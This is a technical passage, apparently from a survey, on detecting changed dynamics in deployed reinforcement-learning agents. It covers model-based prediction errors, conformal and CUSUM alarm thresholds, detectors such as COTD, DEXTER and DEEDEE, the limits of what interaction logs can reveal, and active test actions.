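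Wang and colleagues use a dynamics model to judge unfamiliar actions in offline RL, and they tested how much the model's quality matters. They replaced the model trained for 100,000 steps with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps, which had much larger errors. The resulting policies consistently earned less reward. On one HalfCheetah data set, they could do worse than policies trained by a version of the method with no dynamics model. The experiment did not test fault detection.

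Checking the model on held-out healthy data reveals errors in the situations that the record covers. For other situations, an engineer needs a separate measure of familiarity. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trains an autoencoder on the same data as the world model, so that each prediction comes with an estimate of how far it is from the training data. The paper uses this estimate to steer a planner away from unfamiliar predictions, which improved the planner's performance. A monitor could combine the two signals in the following way:

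| State and action | Prediction error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Normal | No change that the model can detect |
| Familiar | High | The environment has changed, if the model was accurate here on healthy data |
| Unfamiliar | High | Either the environment has changed or the model has not learned this region |
| Unfamiliar | Normal | The same physics in a new region, as with the lunar lander released from an unusual height |

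Disagreement among an ensemble's networks provides similar information, though it is a poor alarm by itself. If the error is high and the networks disagree, the model probably lacked data. Agreement is weaker evidence, because networks trained on almost the same record can make the same mistake. COTD, the detector of Prashant and colleagues, also learns its reconstructions from a finite record, so they can be wrong for the same reasons.

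If the training environment is a simulator, a more direct check is to set the simulator to a logged state, apply the logged action, and compare the result with the model's prediction and the state the robot reached. The model is wrong if the simulator's result matches the robot's state, and the environment has changed if it matches the model's prediction. If the dynamics are random, the engineer has to repeat the simulation many times and compare distributions. The log must also contain the full state, including velocities and contact forces, which robots often cannot measure.

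## From scores to alarms

Engineers usually have to choose an alarm threshold without any examples of faults, because they cannot know in advance which fault will occur. They can use healthy data to control how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, but they have much less control over how quickly it goes off after a fault, because that depends on the fault.

### Thresholds from healthy data

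The simplest rules set the threshold at the mean, a high percentile or the maximum of held-out healthy scores, such as those Haider and colleagues set aside for PEDM in 2023. Suppose that there are 1,000 such scores, that each is the square of a Gaussian prediction error, and that successive steps are independent.

| Threshold | Healthy steps that raise an alarm | Healthy 200-step runs with at least one alarm |
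|---|---|---|
| Mean of the held-out scores | 32% | practically all |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 87% |
| Maximum | 0.1% | 17% |

The mean held-out score is far too low to serve as a threshold, though it is useful as a reference level for detectors that add up scores over time. The maximum gives the fewest false alarms, but it depends on a single observation, so one outlier in the held-out record can raise it so far that the monitor misses real faults. It also tends to rise as the record grows, so monitors that use the same rule with different amounts of data have different false alarm rates. A percentile is more stable, and Haider and colleagues used the 99th in 2024.

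If operators care about false alarms per run, the engineer can take the highest score of each held-out run and set the alarm threshold at a percentile of those maxima. Keeping false alarms to at most 1 per cent of healthy runs takes at least 99 held-out runs. An engineer who records 50 episodes and fits the model to 45 has only five left, and a threshold set at the highest score in those five gives a false alarm in about one healthy run in six.

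A single threshold also works poorly if scores drift during a normal run, so Mittag and colleagues calibrate their own detector, ACTI, separately for each time step and then smooth its scores.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration turns the percentile rule into a guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the held-out scores and $\alpha$ the false alarm rate that the engineer will accept. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest held-out score, with

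$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds it. Take nine held-out scores and $\alpha=0.2$:

0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.42, 0.60

Here $k=\lceil 10\times 0.8\rceil=8$, so the threshold is 0.42. A new score of 0.50 raises an alarm, but 0.40 does not.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the ten scores (the nine old ones and the new one) is equally likely. A healthy new score is then equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. It exceeds 0.42 only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2 in 10. The calculation uses only the ranks, so the guarantee holds even if the scores aren't Gaussian or the dynamics model is inaccurate. An inaccurate model does make the threshold higher and the detector less sensitive.

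The size of the record limits how small $\alpha$ can be. With nine scores, $\alpha$ cannot go below 0.1, because $k$ would then be 10 and there is no tenth score. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible held-out records. With 999 scores and $\alpha=0.01$, the false alarm rate for a single record usually lies between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

Conformal calibration does not measure how many faults the monitor will catch. In the joint example, the motor runs at 80 per cent strength, the noise is 0.1, and the threshold on the squared error gives 1 per cent false alarms. If the policy commands a movement of 2, the monitor flags 92 per cent of the faulty steps. At a command of 0.5 it flags 5.8 per cent, and at 0.1 only 1.2 per cent, barely above the false alarm rate. The healthy record is the same in all three cases, so the engineer could not have predicted these detection rates from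 that record alone.

Exchangeability fails when successive steps are correlated. As an extreme example, suppose each healthy episode has its own constant score, perhaps because the floor differs slightly from day to day, and the engineer takes 1,000 scores from five episodes of 200 steps. The 99th percentile is then the score of the highest episode. A sixth healthy episode has a one in six chance of scoring above it, in which case all 200 of its steps raise an alarm. The average false alarm rate per step is therefore 17 per cent instead of 1 per cent, because the 1,000 scores contain only five independent observations. Using one score per episode restores the guarantee, provided that the episodes are exchangeable.

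### COTD and its claimed guarantee

Prashant and colleagues say their 2025 detector, COTD, can guarantee OOD detection at a confidence level chosen in advance. It is meant to detect both unfamiliar states and changed environments.

COTD uses conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs), which are autoencoders that receive extra information, in this case the current state. The encoder maps the current and next states to a Gaussian distribution over short codes. The decoder reconstructs the next state from one of these codes and the current state. The score is the squared reconstruction error. Like Danesh and Fern's RIQN, COTD does not receive the action, so a new policy requires a new detector.

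1. Train five CVAEs on transitions from the training environment, each from a different random start.
2. Run the policy in the training environment for another $M$ steps. Each step gives five reconstruction errors, one per CVAE. Sort all $5M$ errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The threshold is the error at position $\delta\times 5M$ in the sorted list.
4. During deployment, label a transition as OOD only if all five errors reach the threshold.

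Prashant and colleagues state that this threshold guarantees a true positive rate of $1-\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 should catch 95 per cent of OOD transitions. But every error in the sorted list comes from the training environment. With $M=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is the 250th smallest of 5,000 errors, and 95 per cent of those errors are at least that large. A single CVAE would therefore flag about 95 per cent of transitions from the training environment.

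The problem probably comes from a reversed score. In the paper's general account of conformal prediction, a high score means a good fit, and the method accepts data that score above position $\delta$, which gives the intended fraction $1-\delta$ of healthy data. COTD replaces this score with a reconstruction error, for which a high value means a poor fit, and accepts errors below the same position, so it accepts only a fraction $\delta$ of healthy errors. The paper says that a high guaranteed true positive rate comes with a high false positive rate, and gives this as a reason for using several CVAEs.

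Requiring all five to agree reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the true positive rate. If the five errors were independent, the share of healthy transitions flagged would fall from 95 per cent to $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent. Suppose a fault never makes reconstruction errors smaller, so that each CVAE flags at least 95 per cent of faulty transitions. All five together may then flag only 77 per cent of them if the errors are independent, or 75 per cent in the worst case. To keep the rate at 95 per cent, the threshold would have to move down to position $\delta/5$, which would bring back most of the false alarms.

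The assumption about faults can also be wrong, since the off-centre bearing described earlier lowered the squared error. For a single network that reconstructs the expected next position, a $\delta$ of 0.5 would flag 37 per cent of the transitions with the new bearing, rather than the claimed 50. A CVAE also receives the next state it has to reconstruct, so with a rich enough code it could reproduce an abnormal state with almost no error.

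The procedure can guarantee only an upper limit on false alarms. If $\delta$ is 0.99, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the healthy errors, and at most about 1 per cent of healthy transitions will reach it in all five CVAEs. Even this guarantee requires exchangeable transitions, but COTD's calibration procedure takes $M$ consecutive steps from a running environment, so neighbouring errors are correlated.

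COTD's score separates healthy from altered environments fairly well, whether or not its guarantee holds. Prashant and colleagues tested it on 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. In 1,000 episodes the environment was the same as in training, in 500 it had random physical parameters, and in the other 500 random disturbances changed the agent's actions. Some parameter changes were very large; for example, the pendulum's length was 1 in training and anywhere from 0.1 to 5 in the tests. The table gives AUROCs for COTD, PEDM and DEXTER, a window-based detector described below.

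| Task | Physics: COTD | Physics: PEDM | Physics: DEXTER | Actions: COTD | Actions: PEDM | Actions: DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Ant | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Pendulum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| CartPole | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

COTD had the best average over the two kinds of change in every task, though DEXTER was better on disturbed actions in three of the four tasks and PEDM nearly equalled COTD on Ant. COTD's lead looks larger in the overall AUROC that Prashant and colleagues also report, but only COTD's figure includes results on unfamiliar states in the unchanged environment, which were between 0.77 and 0.94. None of these results test the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

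The detector uses five CVAEs because each additional one reduced false alarms by less than the last and slowed the detector down. Training the CVAEs on pairs of states two steps apart, instead of one, made detection more accurate but delayed it.

### Adding up evidence over time

A threshold on single transitions discards evidence. The motor at 80 per cent strength rarely produces one step that is clearly abnormal, but it produces many steps that are slightly too short. Abraham Wald showed in 1945 how to test a hypothesis while the data are still arriving, by adding up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches an upper or lower limit. A monitor also has to cope with a fault that begins at an unknown moment. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this by never letting the total fall below zero:

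$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ell_t),\qquad \ell_t=\log\frac{P_{\text{deploy}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

The sum starts at $S_0=0$ and is set to zero whenever it would become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $h$. If the first five log ratios are $-0.6$, $0.2$, $-0.3$, $0.7$ and $0.4$, the successive sums are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.7 and 1.1. Without the limit at zero, a long healthy run would build up a large negative total, which the log ratios after a fault would have to cancel before the sum could reach $h$.

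For the weak motor at a constant command of 0.5, the log ratio averages $-0.5$ nats per step while the motor is sound and $+0.5$, the KL divergence, once it is weak. With a threshold of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, the sum needs about

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{0.5}\approx 14$$

steps to reach the threshold after the fault. By comparison, a rule that judges the same log ratio one step at a time, with a threshold that gives one false alarm per 1,000 steps, flags 1.8 per cent of faulty steps. Its average delay is 55 steps.

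The number 1,000 is a lower limit on the average time between false alarms. To see why, consider a second running total that adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the fault:

$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell_t},\qquad R_0=0.$$

In the training environment, the ratio $e^{\ell_t}$ has an expected value of 1, because averaging $P_{\text{deploy}}/P_{\text{train}}$ over next states drawn from $P_{\text{train}}$ adds up the probabilities in $P_{\text{deploy}}$. So $R_t$ grows by 1 per step on average, and its expected value at the first false alarm equals the expected number of steps until that alarm. When the alarm occurs, $R_t$ is at least $e^{h}$, since one of its terms is $e^{S_t}$. The expected number of steps is therefore at least $e^h=1{,}000$. For this motor, it is about 6,400 by a standard approximation.

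Unlike conformal calibration, this argument does not require exchangeable transitions. Each ratio is conditional on the current state and action, so it averages 1 in the training environment no matter how strongly successive states are correlated. However, the training kernel must be correct, because with a wrong dynamics model the log ratio can average more than zero on data from the training environment, which makes false alarms come sooner.

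A robot that takes 50 steps a second completes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, so a threshold of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, allows a false alarm about every 20 seconds, which is too often for most real uses. One false alarm a day means one every 4.3 million steps, which corresponds to a threshold of 15.3. The delay rises only to 31 steps, or 0.6 seconds, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. The policy's behaviour affects the delay more. The joint that moves to a target in ever smaller commands produces 0.78 nats per movement, so even a threshold of 6.9 takes about nine movements to reach.

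The main obstacle is that the log ratio contains $P_{\text{deploy}}$, which the engineer doesn't know. One option is to assume a particular fault. Suppose the monitor is built for a motor at 80 per cent strength. At a command of 0.5, the sum rises by about 2 nats per step if the motor is actually at 50 per cent, and the monitor raises the alarm after three or four steps. But the sum stays level on average if the motor is at 90 per cent, and falls if the motor has become too strong.

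The other option is to replace the log ratio with an ordinary score minus its healthy average, as Nasvytis and colleagues do in DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER that uses CUSUM. They compute the average score $\bar A$ from one half of the held-out episodes. On the other half, they record the highest value the running sum reaches in each episode, and they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of these episodes exceed it.

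This rule is simple and needs no examples of faults, but its sum wanders further and further from zero even without a fault. In a healthy run, $A_t-\bar A$ averages zero, whereas the log ratio has a negative average that keeps pulling its sum back down. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold for a 1 per cent false alarm rate in 200-step episodes. With independent scores, a healthy run of 2,000 steps would raise a false alarm about 80 per cent of the time. Subtracting slightly more than $\bar A$ would fix this, but the rule would then miss very small increases.

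The published procedure for DEXTER+C also computes the threshold from a sum that can fall below zero, but in deployment it uses a sum that is kept at or above zero. The deployment sum is never smaller than the other and is often larger. With independent scores, this difference alone raises the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

### DEXTER and DEEDEE

Adding up scores helps only if each score contains some evidence of the fault, and one-step errors contain very little when only the correlation between successive disturbances changes. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts many images in the same way. DEXTER therefore scores a window of the last 10 states. For each reading in the state, it computes 794 statistics, including the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strengths of different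 frequencies. An isolation forest fitted to windows from the training record then scores these statistics, and DEXTER averages the scores over all readings.

DEXTER and PEDM were tested on policies trained in environments with random noise, which changed partway through each test episode. The noise values were independent before the change, and afterwards each was correlated with the value one or two steps earlier. In one set of tests the noise affected only the agent's readings, and in another it affected the state itself. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59 in the first set and 0.57 in the second, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. DEXTER was best in 28 of the 30 settings.

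Aljaafari and colleagues showed in 2025 that two statistics do about as well as 794. Their detector, DEEDEE, also uses windows of 10 steps and one isolation forest per reading. The abstract speaks of an episode-wise mean and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. In the algorithm, though, both statistics come from the current window. The first is the mean of the reading over the window. The second is

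$$k=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ are the values in the window and $s$ and $\sigma$ are constants. It is large when the latest value is close to the previous nine.

The table shows average AUROCs calculated from the published results. The two noise columns each cover 12 settings on Cartpole and Reacher. The last column covers five severe disturbances of Reacher, such as changed masses and scaled actions, from Haider and colleagues' 2023 tests.

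| Detector | Correlated noise in the readings | Correlated noise in the state | Severe disturbances of Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DEXTER | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| DEEDEE | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 settings with noisy readings, but in their table PEDM is ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. Fitting DEEDEE to 45 episodes of 100 steps took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

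The DEEDEE paper does not explain why the detector catches correlated noise when neither of its statistics measures correlation. The mean alone can explain much of this. The mean of ten independent noise values with variance 1 has a variance of 0.1, because positive and negative values tend to cancel. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous one, the values drift together and the variance of their mean rises to 0.85. If each value instead has that correlation with the one two steps earlier, the variance of the mean is 0.46. So a window mean that was always close to zero in training starts to take large values, even though the variance of the individual values has not changed.

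Using two statistics has drawbacks. Each forest processes one reading at a time, so neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE can detect the robot's bent knee with a high body, where each reading is normal and only the combination is unusual. DEEDEE also needs a width $\sigma$, which its designers tuned on 100 further episodes. If those episodes contained faults, the tuning used information that a real monitor would not have. The designers suggest replacing the tuning with a standard rule that derives the width from the data.

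DEXTER's and DEEDEE's results on the 2023 disturbances look suspicious. On Cartpole, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 for minor disturbances of about 1 per cent and only 0.55 to 0.71 for severe ones, although larger changes should be easier to detect. This is probably because Nasvytis and colleagues report whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC. Several detectors had AUROCs of about 0.25 on minor Cartpole disturbances in the 2023 tests, which this convention would turn into 0.75. DEEDEE's published AUROCs are the same for the minor and severe versions of most disturbances, which also suggests that they reflect something other than the disturbance. The convention cannot explain DEXTER's much higher scores on correlated noise, where many AUROCs exceed 0.85.

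A high AUROC doesn't ensure a useful alarm. With the CUSUM rule, PEDM detected severe Cartpole disturbances after 1 to 3 steps on average, while DEXTER needed 50 steps or more. On Reacher with scaled actions, however, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 but an average detection time of 197 steps in episodes of about 200, so it almost never raised the alarm. A plausible reason is that a few large errors in healthy episodes pushed the threshold up. The size of such errors affects the running sum in CUSUM but has little effect on AUROC.

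### What an alarm does for safety

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough and triggers a response that works. Haider and colleagues tested this in their 2024 robot-arm experiment, where the fallback was to stop moving. For every episode in which the robot dropped the box dangerously, they looked for the last moment at which stopping would have prevented the drop. They worked back from the drop one step at a time, replaying the episode up to each step and stopping the robot there, until stopping prevented the drop. An alarm counted as timely if it came no later than that moment.

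PEDM did best of the three detectors, and the table converts its published rates into numbers of episodes. The conversion assumes that the denominator includes every dangerous episode, even those that stopping could not have prevented, because the rates correspond to whole numbers only in that case.

| Altered environment | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by stopping | Average notice needed (steps) | Timely PEDM alarms | PEDM alarms in episodes without danger |
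|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere in place of the box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Box moves on its own | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

On this reading, PEDM gave a timely alarm in 122 of the 151 preventable cases, but it also raised an alarm in 227 of the 302 episodes in which nothing dangerous happened. Although the environment had changed in those episodes, stopping the robot would have brought no benefit. A stricter threshold would prevent some of these alarms, but it would also delay the useful ones, and the robot needs 10 to 20 steps of notice.

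A heavy box is hard to detect in time. The detectors receive only the positions and movements of the arm and the box, so the box looks normal until the robot touches it. The robot must stop about 19 steps before the drop, so a CUSUM monitor that needs 14 steps after contact to gather evidence would often be too late. PEDM was timely in 13 of 30 cases, and a detector that compares single states with recorded ones was timely in only 3. The single-state detector did best on the box near the table's edge, with 11 timely alarms, because that unusual state is visible from the start.

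The fallback also affects how useful an alarm is. Stopping is reasonable for a robot arm on a table, but a walking robot that stops moving its joints may fall over, and a car has to find a place to park. Stopping would not have averted 41 of the moving-box drops, so no threshold or detector can prevent them, but a fallback that first sets the box down might.

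## What interaction data alone cannot reveal

Often the engineer knows neither transition kernel and has only two sets of logged transitions $(s, a, s')$, one from training and one from deployment, so an alarm rule can use only what those logs contain. Visús and colleagues distinguish between measures that can work with such tuples and measures that need complete models of both MDPs, such as bisimulation metrics. Mittag and colleagues give their detectors the trajectory record but no access to the simulator. With logs alone, some changes cannot be detected, and some apparent changes are not real.

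### Pairs that the policy never visits

Take a 10 by 10 gridworld in which a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The frozen policy always takes the same 18-move route from one corner to the opposite one, so it uses only 18 of the grid's 400 state-action pairs. Suppose the deployed grid has a hole in one cell off this route.

The two logs have exactly the same distribution. For two MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities, *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) writes the KL divergence between logs as a sum over state-action pairs:

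$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{deployment log}\,\|\,\text{training log}) = \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[N(s,a)]\; D(s,a),$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts the visits to a pair and $D(s,a)$ is the KL divergence between the kernels there. This is the earlier chain rule for trajectories, grouped by pair instead of by time step. The 18 pairs on the route have a divergence of zero, and the other 382 have no visits, so the sum is zero however dangerous the hole is. A million episodes give no more evidence than one. The first evidence comes when something puts the agent in the changed cell, and by then it is falling.

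A state-action pair that the policy never visits cannot affect its return. If 3,000 independent episodes pass without a visit to a region, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the agent visits it in fewer than one episode in 1,000. This holds only while the policy, the starting positions and the rest of the environment stay the same. A weak motor or a careless operator may take the agent into regions it had not visited, where it must cope with both the disturbance and any undetected difference from training.

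The engineer can also send the agent to the other pairs on purpose. If the engineer suspects that moves now succeed half the time, each move gives 0.51 nats, so about ten moves per pair give 5 nats. Covering the 382 pairs takes about 3,800 moves, or roughly 190 ordinary episodes, not counting the moves needed to reach each cell. On a real robot, some of those moves would be dangerous, which is presumably why the policy avoids them.

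Gaps in the training record cause a similar problem. If the deployed agent uses a state-action pair that the record lacks, the engineer knows what the pair leads to now but not what it led to in training. A simulator makes this gap easy to fill, since the engineer can place the agent in that state and try the action, but it can't fill gaps in the deployment log.

### Too few visits to compare

When the agent does visit the changed part of a finite environment, a comparison is possible but can be slow. *Identity testing of reversible Markov chains* (2021) gives the number of independent samples needed to tell whether an unknown distribution over $d$ outcomes matches a known one or differs from it by at least $\varepsilon$ in total variation. That number is on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, which for 400 outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about 2,000, up to a constant factor.

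A robot's log is one long run. With a frozen policy, its successive states form a Markov chain, which the observer usually cannot restart. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (2017) studies this case. According to *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (2019), the log length that suffices to test whether the chain matches a reference depends on how often the reference chain visits its rarest state and on its mixing time, which is how long it takes for the chain's state to become nearly independent of where it started.

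Suppose a robot works in two rooms and changes rooms about once every ten hours, or every 1.8 million steps at 50 steps a second. A few thousand steps in the second room might be enough for a monitor to detect the new floor there, but it may have to wait most of a working day to get them. Waiting can make up for a lack of data, but the time needed depends more on how often the robot changes rooms than on how different the floor is.

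#### Continuous states

In a continuous space, each state-action pair appears in the data at most once, so estimating the KL divergence at any pair requires samples from nearby pairs.

Interaction data can suggest that the dynamics have changed when they have not, as in an example adapted from *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that in both environments a motor has full strength when the thirtieth decimal digit of the joint's position is even, and 80 per cent when it is odd. By coincidence, nearly all positions in the training log have an even digit there, and nearly all positions in the deployment log have an odd one. The logs look exactly like those of a motor that has weakened, although the transition kernel is the same. Nobody believes a real motor works this way, but the logs are consistent with it, and we can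 rule it out only by assuming that similar states behave similarly.

Statisticians have proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Shah and Peters showed in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that, for continuous data and without further assumptions, no test can judge whether two variables are independent given a third. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, extended the result to testing whether two samples have the same conditional distribution. For a monitor, this is the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. If a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ for every pair of environments with equal kernels, it detects any real difference with probability at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, such a test would flag a severed motor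 cable at most 1% of the time, whatever the sample size. The theorem assumes independent samples, and there is no reason to expect the correlated steps of a single run to make the task easier.

Useful monitors get around the theorem by giving up the guarantee for strange environments like the one with the thirtieth digit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes one way to do this when the outcome's distribution changes only gradually with the conditions. The test shuffles outcomes between data points with similar conditions and checks whether the real arrangement is unusual compared with the shuffled ones. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) likewise treats such assumptions as necessary for meaningful power. The two-classifier estimate of the KL divergence also assumes that neighbouring pairs behave alike.

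It is hard to choose how similar the conditions must be. Suppose a test groups all commands between 0.4 and 0.6, and a sound joint moves by its command plus noise of 0.1. If commands in that group average 0.45 in training and 0.55 in deployment, the average movements differ by 0.1, even though the joint has not changed. The motor at 80 per cent strength causes an equally large gap at a command of 0.5. Narrower groups shrink the false difference, but groups soon end up empty. Even if the engineer only splits the range of each of HalfCheetah's 23 numbers in two, a robot taking 50 steps a second would need almost two days to put one transition in each group, assuming no two fell in the same one.

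#### How model error turns into distance

A fitted dynamics model does not need groups, but it introduces its own errors. Suppose that in both environments a command $a$ moves the joint by $a - 0.2a^2$, with noise of 0.1, and the engineer fits a straight line. Training commands are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the line fits held-out training data almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.0003 nats per step. In deployment the targets are slightly farther away, so the commands lie between 0.2 and 0.6. The same line now overestimates the movement by 0.008 on average, and the apparent divergence rises to about 0.0078 nats per step, the same figure that the weak motor produced while the joint held still.

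More deployment data makes this mistake worse. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.01, which hides an offset of 0.008. After 10,000 steps it is 0.001, so the offset is eight standard deviations and the monitor reports, with near certainty, a change that did not occur. He et al. identify errors of this type, in the estimated average of one variable given another, as the main cause of false positives in a popular family of kernel-based tests. They also found that tuning such a test to detect more real dependence tends to raise its false alarm rate.

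Access to the simulator removes this difficulty because the engineer no longer has to estimate the training kernel. He et al. point out that knowing one of the conditional distributions exactly is enough for a valid test. A monitor could therefore extend the earlier check that replays logged steps in the simulator. The monitor would replay each step 99 times with fresh randomness, rank the robot's actual movement among the 99 simulated ones, and raise an alarm if the actual movement ranked last too often.

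If the transition kernel is unchanged, the actual movement is the shortest of the hundred in 1 per cent of steps, regardless of the noise distribution or how strongly successive states are correlated. With the motor at 80 per cent strength and a command of 0.5, it is the shortest in about 8 per cent of steps.

This takes 4,950 simulator steps for each second of operation on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second, and like the earlier check, it needs the full state in the log. A harder problem is that no physical robot matches its simulator exactly. If the real joint moves 0.002 farther than the simulated one, with noise of 0.1, the evidence reaches 5 nats after 25,000 steps, or about eight minutes. The test correctly detects that the kernels differ, but the difference is harmless. The engineer still has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

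### A changed policy

The weak motor and a new policy can produce the same states. In the earlier model of a joint at distance $x_t$ from its target, the next distance is $(1-hk)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$, so the states depend only on the product of the motor's health $h$ and the strength $k$ of the policy's correction. If the old policy has $k=1$ and the motor drops to half strength, sequences of states have the same distribution as they would if the motor were repaired and the policy replaced by a gentler one with $k=0.5$. A monitor that records only states cannot distinguish these two cases, whatever score it uses and however long it runs.

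Added noise causes a similar confusion. If an engineer leaves exploration noise on, and the noise in each command is as large as the environment's own, the variance of $x_t$ under the old policy doubles, and the state density looks as it would on rougher ground.

Recording the commands resolves both cases. The half-strength motor turns a command of $-1$ into a movement of $-0.5$, while the sound motor produces the same movement from a command of $-0.5$. Mittag and colleagues explain that a model without actions averages over the actions the policy tends to take, so its predictions are broad and abnormal next states can fall within them. In their tests, the policies chose almost the same action every time in a given state, so the action added little information beyond the state.

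An engineer can also check the policy directly, because its network is available. If the policy is deterministic, feeding each logged reading to the original network should reproduce the logged command. A mismatch means someone has changed the software. The check needs no statistics, but it requires the readings exactly as the network received them, after any filtering.

Commands do not help if the new policy goes outside the training data. If the recorded movement commands stop at 0.5 and a faster policy commands 2, the dynamics model must extrapolate. The engineer then has to run the new policy in the training environment and refit the detector. Mittag and colleagues used 70 fault-free episodes per policy for fitting and calibration. At 1,000 steps per episode and 50 steps a second, that is about 23 minutes of operation, which is easy in a simulator but may be inconvenient on hardware.

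### One log, several causes

Even when an alarm is correct, the cause may remain unknown. For example, a policy might command a force of 10 newtons for 0.1 seconds on a 1-kilogram carriage, starting from rest on a level, frictionless rail. The log contains the motor commands and the speed sensor readings.

| Condition | True speed (m/s) | Speed reading (m/s) | Force delivered (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
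| Everything sound | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Motor at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Load doubles the mass to 2 kg | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Sensor shows half the true speed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 10 |

The three faults give the same reading, so the policy issues the same next command, and without noise the logs stay identical for the whole run. But the consequences differ. If the policy raises its commands until the reading is 1 metre per second, the carriage with the faulty sensor is travelling at 2 metres per second.

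Researchers accept this ambiguity when they build tests. Mittag and colleagues, for example, simulate changed dynamics by multiplying every state change by a single constant, which stands for a shift in mass, friction or motor gain. Their logs contain only the commanded actions.

An alarm does not need to identify the cause if the response is always the same, and stopping the carriage is sensible in all three cases. Compensating requires knowing the cause, because pushing harder helps with a weak motor but makes the sensor fault worse. An added force sensor can identify the weak motor and a second speed sensor can identify the sensor fault, but both add cost and weight and can fail too.

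### Deliberate test actions

Actions chosen to produce evidence can distinguish some of these cases without new hardware. If the rail is turned upright and the motor switched off, the carriage reaches 0.98 metres per second after falling for 0.1 seconds in all three cases, but the faulty sensor reads 0.49. The drop cannot distinguish the weak motor from the heavier load, because the carriage falls at the same rate in both cases. Motor commands cannot distinguish them either, because the resulting speed depends only on the ratio of motor strength to mass. A push from a spring of known force would.

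In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) built an agent that looks for such experiments itself. They give the example of an agent that has learned to land aircraft in crosswinds. When an engine fails, the agent may attribute the odd readings to wind and send more fuel to the engines. An experienced pilot might instead yaw the aircraft from side to side and notice how poorly it responds.

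Their method assumes several training environments that differ in some factors, such as the mass of a block, and share the others, such as the health of the motors. A new mass counts as normal variation. A change in a factor that was constant throughout training counts as out-of-distribution. The method has three steps:

1. The agent interacts with the new environment and picks out the training environments that seem most like it. If it fails to lift a block, these are the ones with heavy blocks.
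2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits this group, together with the new environment, into two clusters of trajectories. The best sequence puts the clusters far apart and keeps each one tight.
3. If the new environment ends up alone in its cluster, the agent flags it.

If the block really is heavy, it behaves like the other heavy blocks under any actions, so no action sequence can distinguish it from them. Some sequence should distinguish it if the block is light and only seems heavy because the motor is weak.

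Sontakke and colleagues tested this in two simulators, with ten random seeds for every combination of factor values. A three-fingered robot trained with blocks of varying mass or size, then faced a change in sensor frame rate, motor damping or block mass. The agent flagged every changed frame rate in all ten runs, but it flagged changes in damping and mass only when they were large enough. It raised no false alarms in any of these experiments, although zero in ten runs for a single setting is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 26 per cent.

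On three simulated walking and running robots, wind was the easiest change to detect. For two of the robots, the agent was poor at detecting a body mass of 0.8 or 1.2 times the normal value. Gravity was hardest because the agent had to recognise it while ignoring differences in mass, and the agent had limited success near the normal value of 9.8. The experiments it found make physical sense. It let itself fall to measure gravity, used its body as a sail to detect wind, and did headstands to test its mass without relying on friction.

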